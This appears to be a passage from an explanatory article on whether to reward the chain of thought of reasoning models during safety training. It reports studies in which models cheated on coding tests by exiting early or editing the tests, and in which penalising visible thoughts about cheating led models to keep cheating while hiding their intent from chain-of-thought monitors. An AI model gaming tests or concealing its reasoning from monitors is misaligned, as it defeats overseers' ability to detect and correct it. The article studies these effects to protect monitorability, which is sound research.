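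In OpenAI's tests, the resulting o1 model was better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks and at answering safe XSTest questions. So rule-citing examples don't have to make a model refuse more. However, o1 was also more capable, and reinforcement learning may have corrected some habits that supervised training alone would have left.

### What happens when reasoning affects the reward

The best evidence for OpenAI's caution comes from coding. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a frontier model had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training, for instance by exiting before all the tests had run. They used GPT-4o to monitor for two widespread cheats of this kind. It caught 95% of cases when it had access to the model's reasoning, but 60% when it had only the actions and outputs.

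In a later experiment, a less advanced model had to fix small programs so that they passed a set of tests, and it could cheat by editing the tests. When rewarded only for passing, the model learned to cheat and wrote openly about it in its reasoning. A GPT-4o monitor that read only this reasoning eventually caught nearly every case. In a second run, the model earned the reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor.

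Penalising reasoning about cheating worked at first. The model cheated no more than before and solved more problems honestly. But later in training it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. The model would discuss plausible ways to fix the program in its reasoning, then edit a test. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" doesn't stop most of the misbehaviour but makes models hide their intent.

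*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) has since reproduced the effect on open models. In other experiments, models that learned to conceal cheating on some tasks also concealed it on tasks they had not been trained on.

Baker and colleagues could detect the change because their tasks made cheating easy to verify. Without such a check, a model that has stopped misbehaving looks the same as one that still misbehaves but no longer mentions it. They therefore suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning a somewhat less capable or more expensive model, in return for leaving its reasoning unrewarded.

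The coding model could gain by hiding its intent because cheating earned the task reward, but a model that refuses because of a keyword has no similar incentive to hide its reason. Still, a grader that rewards careful discussions of harm would encourage the model to write them, whether or not they affected its decision. An open model's refusal is usually predictable before its reasoning begins, so it might be quite easy for training to change the reasoning text without changing the decision.

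SEAR rewards harmful-looking reasoning when the model goes on to decline the request, so a monitor looking for harmful plans would raise many false alarms. The reasoning could also expose dangerous details to anyone who can read it.

### Unrewarded reasoning changes too

Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader doesn't fully protect it from training pressure. Baker and colleagues warned that pressure on the model's outputs might also affect its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both, and later experiments in 2025 found that it does.

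In one of them, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle whose answer it could reliably find only by reading the script that checked it. The reward included a penalty for mentioning this script in the output, but did not depend on the reasoning. The model kept submitting correct answers, but its reasoning mentioned reading the script less often. Qwen3-4B likewise kept relying on a hint that gave away the answer to a question, but mentioned the hint much less in its reasoning.

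Suppose $R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for solving the task and $R_{\text{out}}$ the reward for how the output looks. For reasoning $z$ and output $y$, a basic policy gradient is the average of

$$(R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{out}})\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

The output reward affects the reasoning in two ways. Multiplying $R_{\text{out}}$ by the first gradient reinforces any reasoning that tends to come before a high-scoring output. The second gradient concerns only the output, but it changes parameters that the model also uses to write its reasoning.

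Removing the product of $R_{\text{out}}$ and the first gradient blocks one of the two routes, and using separate models for the reasoning and the output blocks the other. On the puzzle task, doing both eliminated the effect without much loss of reward. On the task with hints, it preserved the mentions of the hint, but the reward fell almost to zero.

The experiments used small models on tasks they could solve while leaving out part of their reasoning. Earlier work suggests that models don't conceal their reasoning when they have to write it down to solve the task. The experiments also didn't involve refusals, but the first route applies to any reward based on the answer, including an outcome-only safety reward.

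### The trade-off that remains

With an outcome-only safety reward, there is no separate task reward, so stopping the answer's score from affecting the reasoning would leave the reasoning with no direct training signal. Refusals might then depend on the reasoning even less than they do now. SEAR also stops the answer's score from affecting the reasoning on harmful prompts. It scores the reasoning for harmful content instead, but this doesn't reward reasoning for helping the model reach a better answer.

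Developers have to choose between shaping the reasoning and being able to trust it as evidence. That evidence is useful for gray-area requests because a refusal alone doesn't show whether the model reacted to a keyword or considered what the answer would enable. A chain of thought can offer clues, as in the checkers example, but they are less reliable if training has rewarded the model for sounding thoughtful.

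The known benefit of rewarding the reasoning is a few points on one small model, while RECAP and the lookup method achieved large gains with rewards based mainly on the answer. For now, improving training prompts and starting points seems safer. As a possible compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest supervising only part of the chain of thought and leaving the rest free for monitoring, but they defer this to future work. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose tests for tracking how much a model's reasoning reveals about its behaviour. Running them before and after training with a method like SEAR would help developers estimate how much less the reasoning reveals in exchange for the extra few points.
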